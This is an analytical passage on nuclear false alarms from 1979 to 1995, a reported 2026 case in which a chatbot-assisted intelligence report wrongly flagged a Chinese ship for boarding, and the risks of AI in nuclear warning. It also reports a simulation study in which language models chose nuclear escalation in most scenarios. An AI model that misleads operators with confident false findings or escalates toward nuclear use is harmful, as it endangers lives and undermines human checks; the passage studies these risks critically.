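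A second possible motive was rivalry between military services. In 1997 the Russian newspaper Izvestia cited "well-informed sources" who said there had been a proposal to put missile defense under the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, who ran the land-based missiles. The incident gave the officers who stood to lose control a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were and delay the change. According to Russia Matters, the Strategic Missile Forces did take over parts of the warning system between 1997 and 1999.

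The evidence for the first motive is much better, because Yeltsin and Kolesnikov openly used the rocket to answer critics of the army. The account of the rivalry comes from unnamed sources who spoke two years later. The rivalry might help explain who telephoned Interfax with a story about a successful interception, but nobody has identified the caller.

Neither motive shows that the briefcase story was false, because a government that wanted to look strong would have publicized a real alert as eagerly as an invented one. The motives mainly weaken Yeltsin's word as evidence, which would otherwise be the best available. Russian officers had their own reason to play the incident down, since a real scare over a research rocket would have embarrassed them. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian military research institute, told Hoffman that he saw no danger in it, "none at all".

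### Did the silence of the missiles prove anything?

In *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* (PONARS Eurasia, 1997), Sokov drew a different lesson. Norway was planning to launch a similar rocket the following January. Some people suspected that Russia had a "dead hand" system that would fire its missiles automatically on warning of an attack. If they were right, the world had barely escaped a nuclear war in 1995, and the next rocket could start one.

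Sokov treated the incident as a crucial test of this suspicion. A system that launches automatically on warning should have launched in January 1995, when computers identified the rocket as a combat missile. Russia launched no missiles, so he concluded that it had no such system and that Norway could safely go ahead.

The inference is a strong argument against the existence of the machine people feared in this case, one that is always on and fires at any warning. It also holds if Podvig's doubts about the briefcase are right. If the alarm got no farther than the early-warning army, people there could still stop it, which would have been impossible if the radar's computers had been wired to the missiles.

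But the incident proves little about automatic systems with stricter conditions. Podvig describes a warning system that distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. A machine set to respond only to a massive launch would not have responded to one rocket. A machine that someone had to switch on during a crisis would have been off, since there was no crisis in January 1995. Perimeter would have done nothing even in an automatic mode, because it required nuclear explosions first. The incident therefore can't show whether Perimeter was automatic. The Soviet documents that Podvig cites are much better evidence on that question.

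### The next rocket

After two meetings at the Russian Foreign Ministry, the Norwegian and Russian governments declared the matter closed, calling it a misunderstanding that should not happen again. Norway then updated its notification procedures, according to Podvig, who does not describe the changes. After the matter was closed, Sokov recommended advance notification and, in the longer run, an international regime for certain civilian launches.

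*The CAPER Project*, a report on a NASA grant, records that the scientists postponed the follow-up flight from January 1998 to January 1999. That month Norway launched a research rocket, almost certainly this one, after notifying Russia. The Strategic Missile Forces, which now spoke for the warning system, announced the same day that their sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that it posed no threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* inferred that communication between Russia's foreign and defense ministries had improved and that the warning computers had become better at recognizing harmless rockets.

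The first inference is more convincing. Officers who expected a large rocket from Andøya could have easily dismissed an alarm, even if their computers still misidentified it as a Trident. After 1995 they also had a strong reason to look out for Norwegian notices, so one launch without incident is limited evidence that the problem was fixed for good. The US–Soviet agreement on announcing missile launches did not cover the 1995 rocket because it was a scientific rocket, and Chatham House points out that Russia and Norway still have no dedicated center for exchanging such warnings.

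## AI in warning systems and the US–China incident reported in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on September 18. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from the article's four anonymous sources.

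As in the earlier alarms, armed forces began to move because of a machine's mistake before anyone had checked its output against the evidence. But this episode did not involve a missile-warning system, and nobody has reported that nuclear forces reacted.

### What happened to the Chinese ship

The shipping news site gCaptain summarized CNN's story in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). According to the summary, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

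The military believed the report and began planning to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

CNN's account omits the exact date, how long the alarm lasted, and how close the boarding party came to the ship. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying and did not say where it was bound. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

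No official account fills these gaps. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Feng quoted two Chinese analysts but no Chinese official. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. But their letter relied on public reports and referred only to a "potential AI-hallucination". IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures.

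### Did it almost start a war?

One of CNN's sources said that the episode "almost started a war". Feng attributes the phrase to CNN's "sources", plural. Biddle (2026) put the claim in the headline of a commentary in The Intercept, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, and wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction.

The published evidence doesn't support the headline. A war would have required the boarding to go ahead, the crew or the Chinese navy to resist or China to retaliate, and both governments then to let the fighting spread. Nuclear use would have required several more steps. The source may know of something that made these steps likely, such as a Chinese warship nearby, but secondhand accounts of CNN's story include nothing like that.

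In an older case, in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China angrily demanded an apology and did not get one, but there was no fighting. The comparison is imperfect, because China agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous. Still, the case shows that American intelligence could make almost the same mistake without AI, and that a serious confrontation over it could stay diplomatic.

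Analysts also had more time to check than they would have had with a missile. American forces could presumably have followed the ship for hours or days while analysts reread the intercepts. If the forces were in a hurry, the reason is not public.

### Why a chatbot's mistake was convincing

The report's familiar format apparently made the chatbot's conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work. NORAD's line checks caused similar confusion in June 1980 because they looked like real attack reports. Readers of an intelligence report normally assume that a person has weighed the sources. Here the chatbot had done some of the weighing, and readers could see little sign of that in the finished report.

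Combining sources may have added to the problem. A report that draws on both public information and intercepted signals looks better supported than one that uses either alone. But if a single chatbot interpreted both, one misreading could make them seem to agree, which would be a common-cause failure. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that the remedy was the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. That check works only if someone goes back to each source separately, as officials eventually did in this case.

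The US military had no common rule requiring such a check. CNN reported that military and intelligence organizations used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, partly by speeding up the use of intelligence. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a GAO finding that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. There is no evidence that a fully staffed office would have caught the report in this incident.

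The senators wanted standards strict enough that no intelligence report sent out would contain an AI-generated error. That goal is about as unrealistic as Brezhnev's demand in 1979 to exclude false alarms "all 100 per cent". A more practical rule for AI would require somebody to read the original intelligence before aircraft take off. Strategic Air Command adopted a similar rule after June 1980, which under most conditions required its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with direct sensor data before alerting the bomber crews.

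The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. If those reports are right, this error was different in kind from the mistake about the ship. Better reasoning by the AI might have prevented the mistake about the ship, but it would not necessarily reveal that geographical data is out of date.

### Three jobs for AI in nuclear warning

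Military officials have shown interest in using AI to support nuclear decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but that commanders must never let it make the decisions. AI could sort sensor data, combine information from different sources, and summarize the situation for a leader.

Blair's figures for the American system give a rough ceiling on the time each could save.

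| Use of AI | Step it could shorten | Most it could save |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data | First assessment by warning crews | 3 minutes |
| Fusing sources | Comparison of reports within that assessment | Part of the same 3 minutes |
| Summarizing for a leader | Briefing | ½ minute when the briefing is shortest, more when it is longer |

A president with six minutes to decide would gain up to three and a half more. But in June 1980, officers took two to three minutes to recognize that no sensor readings supported the reported attack. If a machine replaced the first assessment, it would save about the same minutes that people used to find the error, so the president would have longer to decide but would be acting on a less thoroughly checked warning.

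**Sorting sensor data** is the most promising of the three uses. Warning computers have long done some of it. Software that learns from examples might be better than the programs of 1983 and 1995 at distinguishing sunlight on clouds from a missile's exhaust, or a research rocket from a Trident missile. If so, it would prevent some false alarms, which is more useful than saving minutes after an alarm has started.

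No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so AI warning software would have to learn what one looks like from test launches and simulations. Many of the false alarms came from events that nobody had expected, such as the reflections of September 1983. Software trained on past data could misjudge the next such event and still give its report a high reliability rating, as the Soviet computer did. Officers can guard against this if they can still see the raw data and have time to examine it. Otherwise, the software only gives them a conclusion sooner, and they cannot check it.

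Fusing sources could help officers notice a conflict between sensors. A program that reported "2,020 missiles on the display, none on any satellite or radar" would have been useful in 1980. But the northern radars cannot detect missiles below the horizon, and until they can confirm a satellite's report, a fused estimate still rests on satellite data and the program's assumptions. If leaders decide not to wait for the radar because the score is high, they gain time by giving up dual phenomenology.

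The Soviet Union tried a crude form of fusion during the war scare of the early 1980s. An American intelligence review completed in 1990 described a KGB computer model that combined tens of thousands of weighted military, economic and political factors into a single measure of Soviet strength relative to the United States. The KGB used it to help judge the danger of an American first strike. The result was unreliable however many factors the model included, because people had chosen the weights and some reports from abroad were exaggerated. Presenting the result as a single number also made these weaknesses hard to see.

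Using AI to summarize a warning for a leader saves the least time in the most urgent cases. A good summary would help a president who has just woken up, particularly if it included what the sensors had not detected. But leaving out a single doubt could change the decision, and the president would have almost no means of checking the summary. Officials in the ship incident could go back to the intercepts, but a president in the last minutes of a missile warning could not do the same.

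### Do people defer to automated advice?

The value of human control depends partly on whether people are willing to overrule a machine. Psychologists call the tendency to trust automated advice too much "automation bias."

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid that pointed out events they needed to respond to. The researchers told them that the aid was not perfect but the gauges were. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid gave instructions that the gauges contradicted, the students usually followed the aid.

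The students had no special training and nothing serious was at stake, so the exact figures don't apply to a command post. But trained soldiers have made similar errors. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

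A larger experiment suggests that deference depends on how much people know about AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. After answering, many participants received advice attributed to either a person or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more experience tended to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most experienced. This fits Petrov, who had helped debug the computer he overruled. The results also suggest that a short introductory course could make officers more deferential.

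None of these studies put people in charge of nuclear weapons, and no experiment can reproduce that pressure. The record of false alarms is more encouraging than the experiments, since officers in 1979, 1980 and 1983 rejected their computers' warnings. But those warnings contained fairly obvious errors, such as missile counts that differed from one command post to the next. An officer would have fewer clues that a chatbot was wrong if it justified its answer in fluent prose.

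Researchers have also let language models make the decisions in simulated crises. The OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026) summarizes a King's College London study in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the scenarios. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an internet forum, objects to one of the game's rules. Once a model had chosen a nuclear step, chance could push its move one to three steps higher on an escalation ladder with only nine steps left before all-out nuclear war.

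OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because this rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. Only Google's Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The critique is right that an accident built into the game is poor evidence of a model's own choices, but it does not account for the other results. GPT-5.2 still crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every game it played against a deadline. The study measured what models choose in a game and did not test whether a president would listen to them.

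### Would AI make nuclear decisions safer?

Optimists doubt that any leader would hand a nuclear decision to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that proposing this would end an elected leader's career, and cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has authority to order a nuclear launch.

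This is a convincing argument against deliberately delegating a launch decision, but it applies much less to the information that reaches the leader. Nobody delegated the decision to board the Chinese ship, and Biddle points out that the chatbot was under direct human supervision when it misled the military.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, are more worried about the people in charge. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020), they argued that human minds are badly suited to nuclear decisions. People grow numb as the number of possible deaths rises, and under pressure they let one prominent goal, such as national security, crowd out everything else. Supporters of AI could answer that an overloaded leader needs help sorting information, but that help would also influence which goal seems most prominent. A summary that opens with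 the number of incoming missiles might therefore make the problem worse.

A government might also automate its forces to frighten an opponent. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025) with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and the British public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and made nuclear threats. They found that threats backed by an automated launch system could be more credible than other nuclear threats and could make respondents more willing to back down. In theory, this is because a leader who has given up control can no longer be talked out of a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such a system extremely dangerous because it would remove the people who might recognize a false alarm. Their result still gives a reckless government a reason to build one, although survey answers are only a rough guide to how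 a cabinet would behave.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct a fail-safe review, a systematic search for ways that an accident, a false warning, a cyberattack or an unauthorized act could lead to nuclear use. In December 2021, Congress passed a defense law requiring such a review of the American system. The case for these reviews doesn't depend on whether the optimists are right about AI. Reviewers could feed an AI warning aid false data in a test facility, as NORAD learned to do with its computers after 1979, and measure how often officers still catch the error.

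### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the most detailed promise in 2022, when they told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged Russia and China to make a comparable promise. Russia had not made one at that point. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it.

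Either country could let AI assess a warning and write the president's briefing without violating the statement by Biden and Xi, because it covers only the decision. The Western promise also covers the information behind the decision, but it requires only that people be involved. The analyst and the officers in the ship incident would have met that requirement. The promise does not require that people have the time or the raw data to check the AI's output.

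These are political commitments, without inspections or penalties, and a new administration can drop its predecessor's rules. Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, came with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, which Warner, Reed and Coons criticized in their letter. The revocation did not repeal a December 2024 defense law, in which Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That principle protects against a machine launching weapons by itself, but a president could still order a launch because of a false report.

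## What stopped the alarms, and how close they came to war

There is no good evidence that any leader considered launching missiles during the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. The alarms ended for different reasons. In 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars did not detect the attack shown on the display. In 1983, a satellite raised the alarm, and Soviet radars could not yet confirm or refute it. In 1995, the radar had detected a real rocket, and officers had to work out what it was. The table compares these cases with the mistaken report about a Chinese ship in 2026. The column for 1980 covers only June 3.

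| | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 | January 1995 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Simulated attack on live screens | Faulty chip in a message device | Satellite system, probably misled by sunlight | Research rocket that resembled a Trident | Chatbot's reading of intelligence |
| Time until judged false | Under 6 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes informally, about 15 for NORAD's assessment | Under 5 minutes | Unclear, reportedly about 10 minutes | Not public |
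| Independent evidence | Satellites and radars, showing nothing | Satellites and radars, showing nothing | No radar data yet | Satellites, showing no ICBMs | The original intelligence |
| Who judged | Officers at several command posts | Officers at several command posts | Petrov, then probably his superiors | Disputed | Unnamed officials |
| Highest level reached | Threat Assessment Conference | Threat Assessment Conference | Probably the General Staff | Probably the early-warning army; Yeltsin, by his own account | Not public |
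| Action taken | Fighters and a command plane took off | Bombers started engines; a command plane took off | None known | None well documented | Aircraft took off; a boarding party prepared |
| Repair | Separate test facility | New message format; sensor check before alerting crews | New software; second viewing angle | Better launch notices | None reported |

Visible military activity does not reliably show how far up the chain of command an alarm went. American planes took off on alarms that never reached the president, while the 1983 alarm probably reached the top of the Soviet military without any known movement of forces. Much of this difference comes from how ready the two countries kept their bombers. The Soviet Union, as Podvig notes, did not keep its bombers on high alert, so it had no crews standing by to send to their planes.

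### Which safeguard did the work?

Forden credits satellites with stopping three of the four nuclear alarms, all except the one in 1983. He is right about November 1979. Wright stresses that the screens showed exactly what an all-out attack on command posts, bombers and missile silos should look like, so the pattern gave officers little reason for doubt, and they needed the sensors to recognize the alarm as false. In June 1980 they had the sensors too, but the pattern was also absurd, so they would probably have distrusted the display even with a satellite out of service.

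Forden's claim is weaker for 1995. He argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was following the rocket. That holds for ICBMs, but the satellites could not reliably detect launches from submarines. Having time to watch the rocket probably helped more. A single rocket was flying north, and the radar crew could track it until its path showed that it was not an attack, which is possible only when there are minutes to spare.

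Petrov's judgment, which usually gets the credit for 1983, relied on two other safeguards: an implausible attack pattern (five missiles) and a political situation in which a sudden attack made little sense. He gave these more weight than the computer's reliability rating, which another officer might not have done. Blair, quoted by Chatham House, thought Petrov had not been conditioned to respond to warnings by "checking boxes". Petrov was on duty only as a substitute, but his presence was less critical than in the popular story because there were command centers above him.

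The Soviet officers' distrust of their equipment was also a safeguard, though a less reassuring one. Better warning equipment should produce fewer false alarms, but its operators may be more likely to believe the ones that remain.

The American system also separated the command that judged an attack from the command that would respond to it. Hart and Goldwater asked several officials whether to combine the two and found nobody in favor, though they admitted that the question had received almost no formal study. The argument for keeping them apart was that both jobs would fall at a moment of "incredible tension" and called for different kinds of thinking. Another argument is that Strategic Air Command, unlike NORAD, had bombers to save, which gave it a reason to act on a doubtful warning.

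### Normal accidents

Harold Brown took these events as evidence that people could be relied on to catch machine errors. Time quotes him assuring Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater also thought the system as a whole had worked, but they were more guarded about the future. They wrote that false alerts "will occur" and that the country must rely on the collective judgment of the people running the system.

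In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified records to challenge this confidence. He built on the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow looked at two properties of a technology:

- **Complexity.** The parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.
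- **Tight coupling.** Each step follows quickly from the one before, which leaves little time or slack to catch a mistake.

In a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into a large failure before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such failures "normal accidents" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

If the most detailed account is right, the November 1979 alarm fits the description well, because several minor faults and a coincidence combined in a way nobody had foreseen.

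Sagan argues that safeguards can cause failures too. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, he writes that each extra precaution makes a system more complex and gives its operators a false sense of confidence. He calls this "the problem of redundancy problem", and his example is from August 2007, when an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base to Barksdale, apparently without knowing they were on board. The phrase is also the title of his paper about adding guards at nuclear plants. The note *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), which recommends that paper, lists common-mode faults, or common-cause failures, first among its reasons why redundancy can backfire. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else will check after them.

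The false alarms support him here. Engineers chose the line checks of June 1980, the backup line of November 1979 and the sideways view of the Soviet satellites to improve reliability, and each contributed to a false alarm.

Redundancy also helped officers in 1979 and 1980, because direct lines from the sensors to the command posts bypassed the computers that had failed. When engineers design a second path, they can check whether it is independent of the first in this way, though they will never find every part the two share.

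### Do organizations learn?

Sagan also argued that organizations learn poorly from their failures. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the false warnings were symptoms of more serious design flaws in the command system, and that officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape.

Brown promised in 1979 that the problem could not recur, but within four months test data passed as real twice more, which is good evidence for this view. Forden gives a later example of what he calls solving the "last problem". After the 1995 alarm, the Clinton administration proposed a joint center where Russians and Americans would share warning data. Planners chose an old schoolhouse nearly an hour from downtown Moscow. American officials conceded that in 1995 the center would only have helped to pass on the launch notice. Forden's deeper objection is that Russia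 would never have trusted the United States to report an American attack.

Some institutional problems attracted little attention because they were dull. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon bought missile-warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers. An upgrade typically took five to seven years, and most of the equipment was obsolete before anyone used it. The senators found no sign that divided management had contributed to the June alarms, but they worried about its long-term effects.

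Yet the Americans did learn something. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not set off alert measures. If he was right, the machines went on failing, as Perrow would expect, while people and procedures got better at containing the failures. Sagan's objection to redundancy also does not apply to some of the repairs. The separate test facility and the new message format made the warning system simpler by removing a dangerous connection rather than adding another safeguard to it.

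### The case for reliable organizations

The opposing school studies what it calls high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Its members don't believe that people are perfectly rational. As Sagan fairly summarized them, in a passage that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes, they believe that organizations "properly designed and managed" can compensate for human frailties. The essay lists the conditions they consider important:

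- Leaders give safety a high priority and say so consistently.
- Independent channels back each other up.
- The people closest to a problem have the authority to act on it.
- Staff share a strong safety culture and train continuously.
- The organization learns from accidents and near misses, and rehearses failures that have not happened yet.

American missile warning met several of these conditions. It had independent sensors, plenty of practice, and officers at four posts who could each question the data.

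Sagan replied by treating the nuclear forces as a hard test for his own side. The forces had money, discipline, constant training, and leaders who dreaded an accident. If good organization could make a dangerous technology safe anywhere, it should have done so there, but he still found a history of close calls that had stayed out of public view. He also doubted that safety could ever be the first priority. In a passage from the book's conclusion reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he observes that leaders demanded forces that would always work, even after a catastrophic attack, and would never have a serious accident. These demands conflict because keeping a missile ready to launch in a minute makes it more dependable in a war but also makes mistakes more dangerous.

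He conceded more than his reputation suggests, writing that the military had performed "with less success than we knew" but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". A theory that predicts only trouble has difficulty explaining that unexpected success.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) treat these as the two prominent sociological approaches to safety and criticize both. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue that the findings about reliable organizations have limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and that safety needs a systems approach. One difficulty is that reliability and safety are different. In June 1980, for example, the display device reliably delivered incorrect messages to the other command posts.

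Perrow's theory explains why the false alarms kept happening and why their causes were so odd. It also fits how far the errors spread. They quickly reached the bombers, whose crews started their engines within about two minutes. They never got far toward a missile launch, which was much more loosely linked to the warning display because officers first had to hold conferences, bring in the president and obtain an order. High-reliability theory explains why officers used that slack well. Neither theory implies that they would have done as well with less of it.

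### What "no war followed" can prove

Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same history. Patricia Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) examined 13 incidents in *Too Close for Comfort* and concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?*. He found that the people in charge had nearly always been prudent, and rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

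The absence of war is only weak evidence of how close these alarms came to causing one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five alarms (the four nuclear cases plus June 6, 1980) had a one-in-ten chance of causing a war. All five would still have passed without one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent if the chance was one in a thousand. The risk per alarm is a hundred times lower in the second case, but the peaceful outcome is less than twice as likely. Anyone who was unsure between the two beforehand should therefore remain fairly unsure.

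Survivorship bias weakens the inference further. If an alarm had led to a war that destroyed civilization, nobody would now be studying the safety record, so anyone who studies it will find no such war, whether the system was safe or they were lucky. The effect is only partial, because many people would probably survive even a very large nuclear war, and some of them would study the record.

Martin Hellman, an engineer, compares each year without a nuclear war to a coin toss that lands on tails. If the coin always fell flat at once, a row of tails means it is probably weighted toward tails, but the row is much less reassuring if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge first. The comparison is useful, but it requires judging how close each alarm came to war, and Lewis and Tertrais disagree about that.

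A sensible way to judge how close a false alarm came to war is to ask what else would have had to go wrong, and whether a single cause could have led to all of it. In June 1980, for example, the officers would have had to ignore sensor readings that showed no missiles, senior commanders would have had to agree with them, and the president would have had to order a launch. Fear of an imminent attack could have made all three more likely, so nobody should treat them as independent. It also matters whether a safeguard was part of the design, like the direct sensor lines, or a matter of chance, like Petrov being on duty that night.

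Even a good record applies only to the system that produced it. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* warns that nuclear command systems will become less reliable unless engineers return to rigorous methods. It also argues for excluding AI from these systems because nobody can give adequate assurance of how it will behave.

### Secrecy, pride and headlines

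Governments kept many of these events secret, some for decades. The Soviet alarm of 1983 became public in the 1990s, and the American alarm of May 28, 1980, became public in 2012. *Too Close for Comfort* lists no incidents from China or North Korea, but warns against taking this to mean there were none. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet cases are known. He mentions a case from March 1979 that has received almost no attention, in which a Soviet system processed the track of an American missile used for calibration as if it were a real attack.

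Hidden alarms do not necessarily make the record look worse. If officers dismissed a hundred unknown alarms within a minute each, the warning system was less accurate than it seems, but the officers were more dependable. Secrecy more clearly harms learning. Podvig notes that nobody keeps a systematic account of these incidents, so one part of a nuclear force may never hear of another's mistakes. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation adds that people conceal incidents to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation, and Petrov's reprimand would have given other officers more reason to do so.

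Officials who speak about an alarm have reasons to play it down. In June 1980 they told reporters that both alerts had lasted three minutes, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false ‘alert’*. Three minutes was roughly how long it took to recognize the data as false, but Strategic Air Command's alerts lasted 33 and 17 minutes.

Journalists and campaigners have the opposite incentive. CNN's headline called the incident with the Chinese ship a "close call". *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), published the same day, went much further in its headline, though the underlying report described plans to intercept one ship. Politicians can also gain from a frightening story, as Yeltsin did in 1995.

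These motives don't prove that any particular account is false. Blair, who campaigned against launch on warning, called September 1983 "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war", according to Nautilus, a science magazine, and he may have been right. But testimony deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as with Brown's criticism of the 1979 takeoffs and Blair's later message about Yeltsin's briefcase.

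### The same alarms in a crisis

All four nuclear alarms came when neither side had strong reason to expect an attack that day. Sagan thought the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with serious tension with Moscow or with Soviet missile tests.

A false alarm could realistically have coincided with real launches. On March 15, 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, and the projected impact area of one looked unusual enough for the Pentagon to hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If the exercise had coincided with the June 3 alarm 11 weeks later, the satellites would have detected real launches while the display showed 200 submarine missiles. Officers would still have noticed that the numbers did not match, but they would have lost their best reason for dismissing the alarm, which was that the sensors had detected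 nothing.

Precautions are also more dangerous during a crisis. Borning (1987) asked what risks arise when one or both powers put their nuclear forces on alert. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how the chain reaction that reporters asked about in June 1980 could sustain itself, because the other side's preparations would seem to confirm the original alarm. A second sensor would not protect against this, since it would correctly detect real preparations.

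Tension can also reduce the risk. Podvig sees some evidence that the danger of escalation during the war in Ukraine has made all parties more cautious. In a crisis, senior people would already be awake and talking to each other, which could save several minutes.

If political tensions had been higher, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 would probably still have ended without a launch, because the sensors would have shown no missiles. But the bombers might well have taken off. The Norwegian rocket would have been harder to dismiss if Russia had been expecting a submarine attack, although Norway might then have postponed the flight. Even so, one rocket was a weak reason to start a war. A Soviet weapons official told Podvig that the leadership might not have retaliated even for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because it would have assumed an accident.

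A crisis would have made the most difference to the false alarm of September 1983. Petrov would have had much less political reason to doubt the warning, and five missiles might have looked like the first of many. The General Staff would have had more reason to believe the computer and issue the preliminary command before its radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

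## Why most attack alarms are false, and what extra minutes buy

In 1979, American officers conferred about a possible missile attack about every five days. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 Missile Display Conferences on possible threats that year, on top of 1,544 routine ones about harmless events or changes to the sensors. In the first half of 1980, they counted 69 on possible threats and 2,159 routine ones. Over those 18 months, officers convened four Threat Assessment Conferences, none of which concerned a real attack.

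Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives NORAD's counts for a longer period.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
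| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, there were 999 possible threats and six Threat Assessment Conferences. The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold, but the danger may not have risen. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference. The absence of Threat Assessment Conferences after 1980 may also reflect a change of procedure, since NORAD's commander had become less likely to convene one unless the sensor site confirmed the report.

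### How rare attacks make alarms false

With hundreds of false alarms a year and no attacks on record, an officer who sees a new alarm should start by assuming that it is false. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much evidence it should take to change that view:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The left side is the probability of an attack given an alarm. On the right, P(alarm | attack) is the chance that the sensors would report a real attack, P(attack) is the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm, and P(alarm) is the chance of an alarm for any reason. If attacks are very rare and alarms are common, the probability on the left is tiny even if the sensors never miss an attack.

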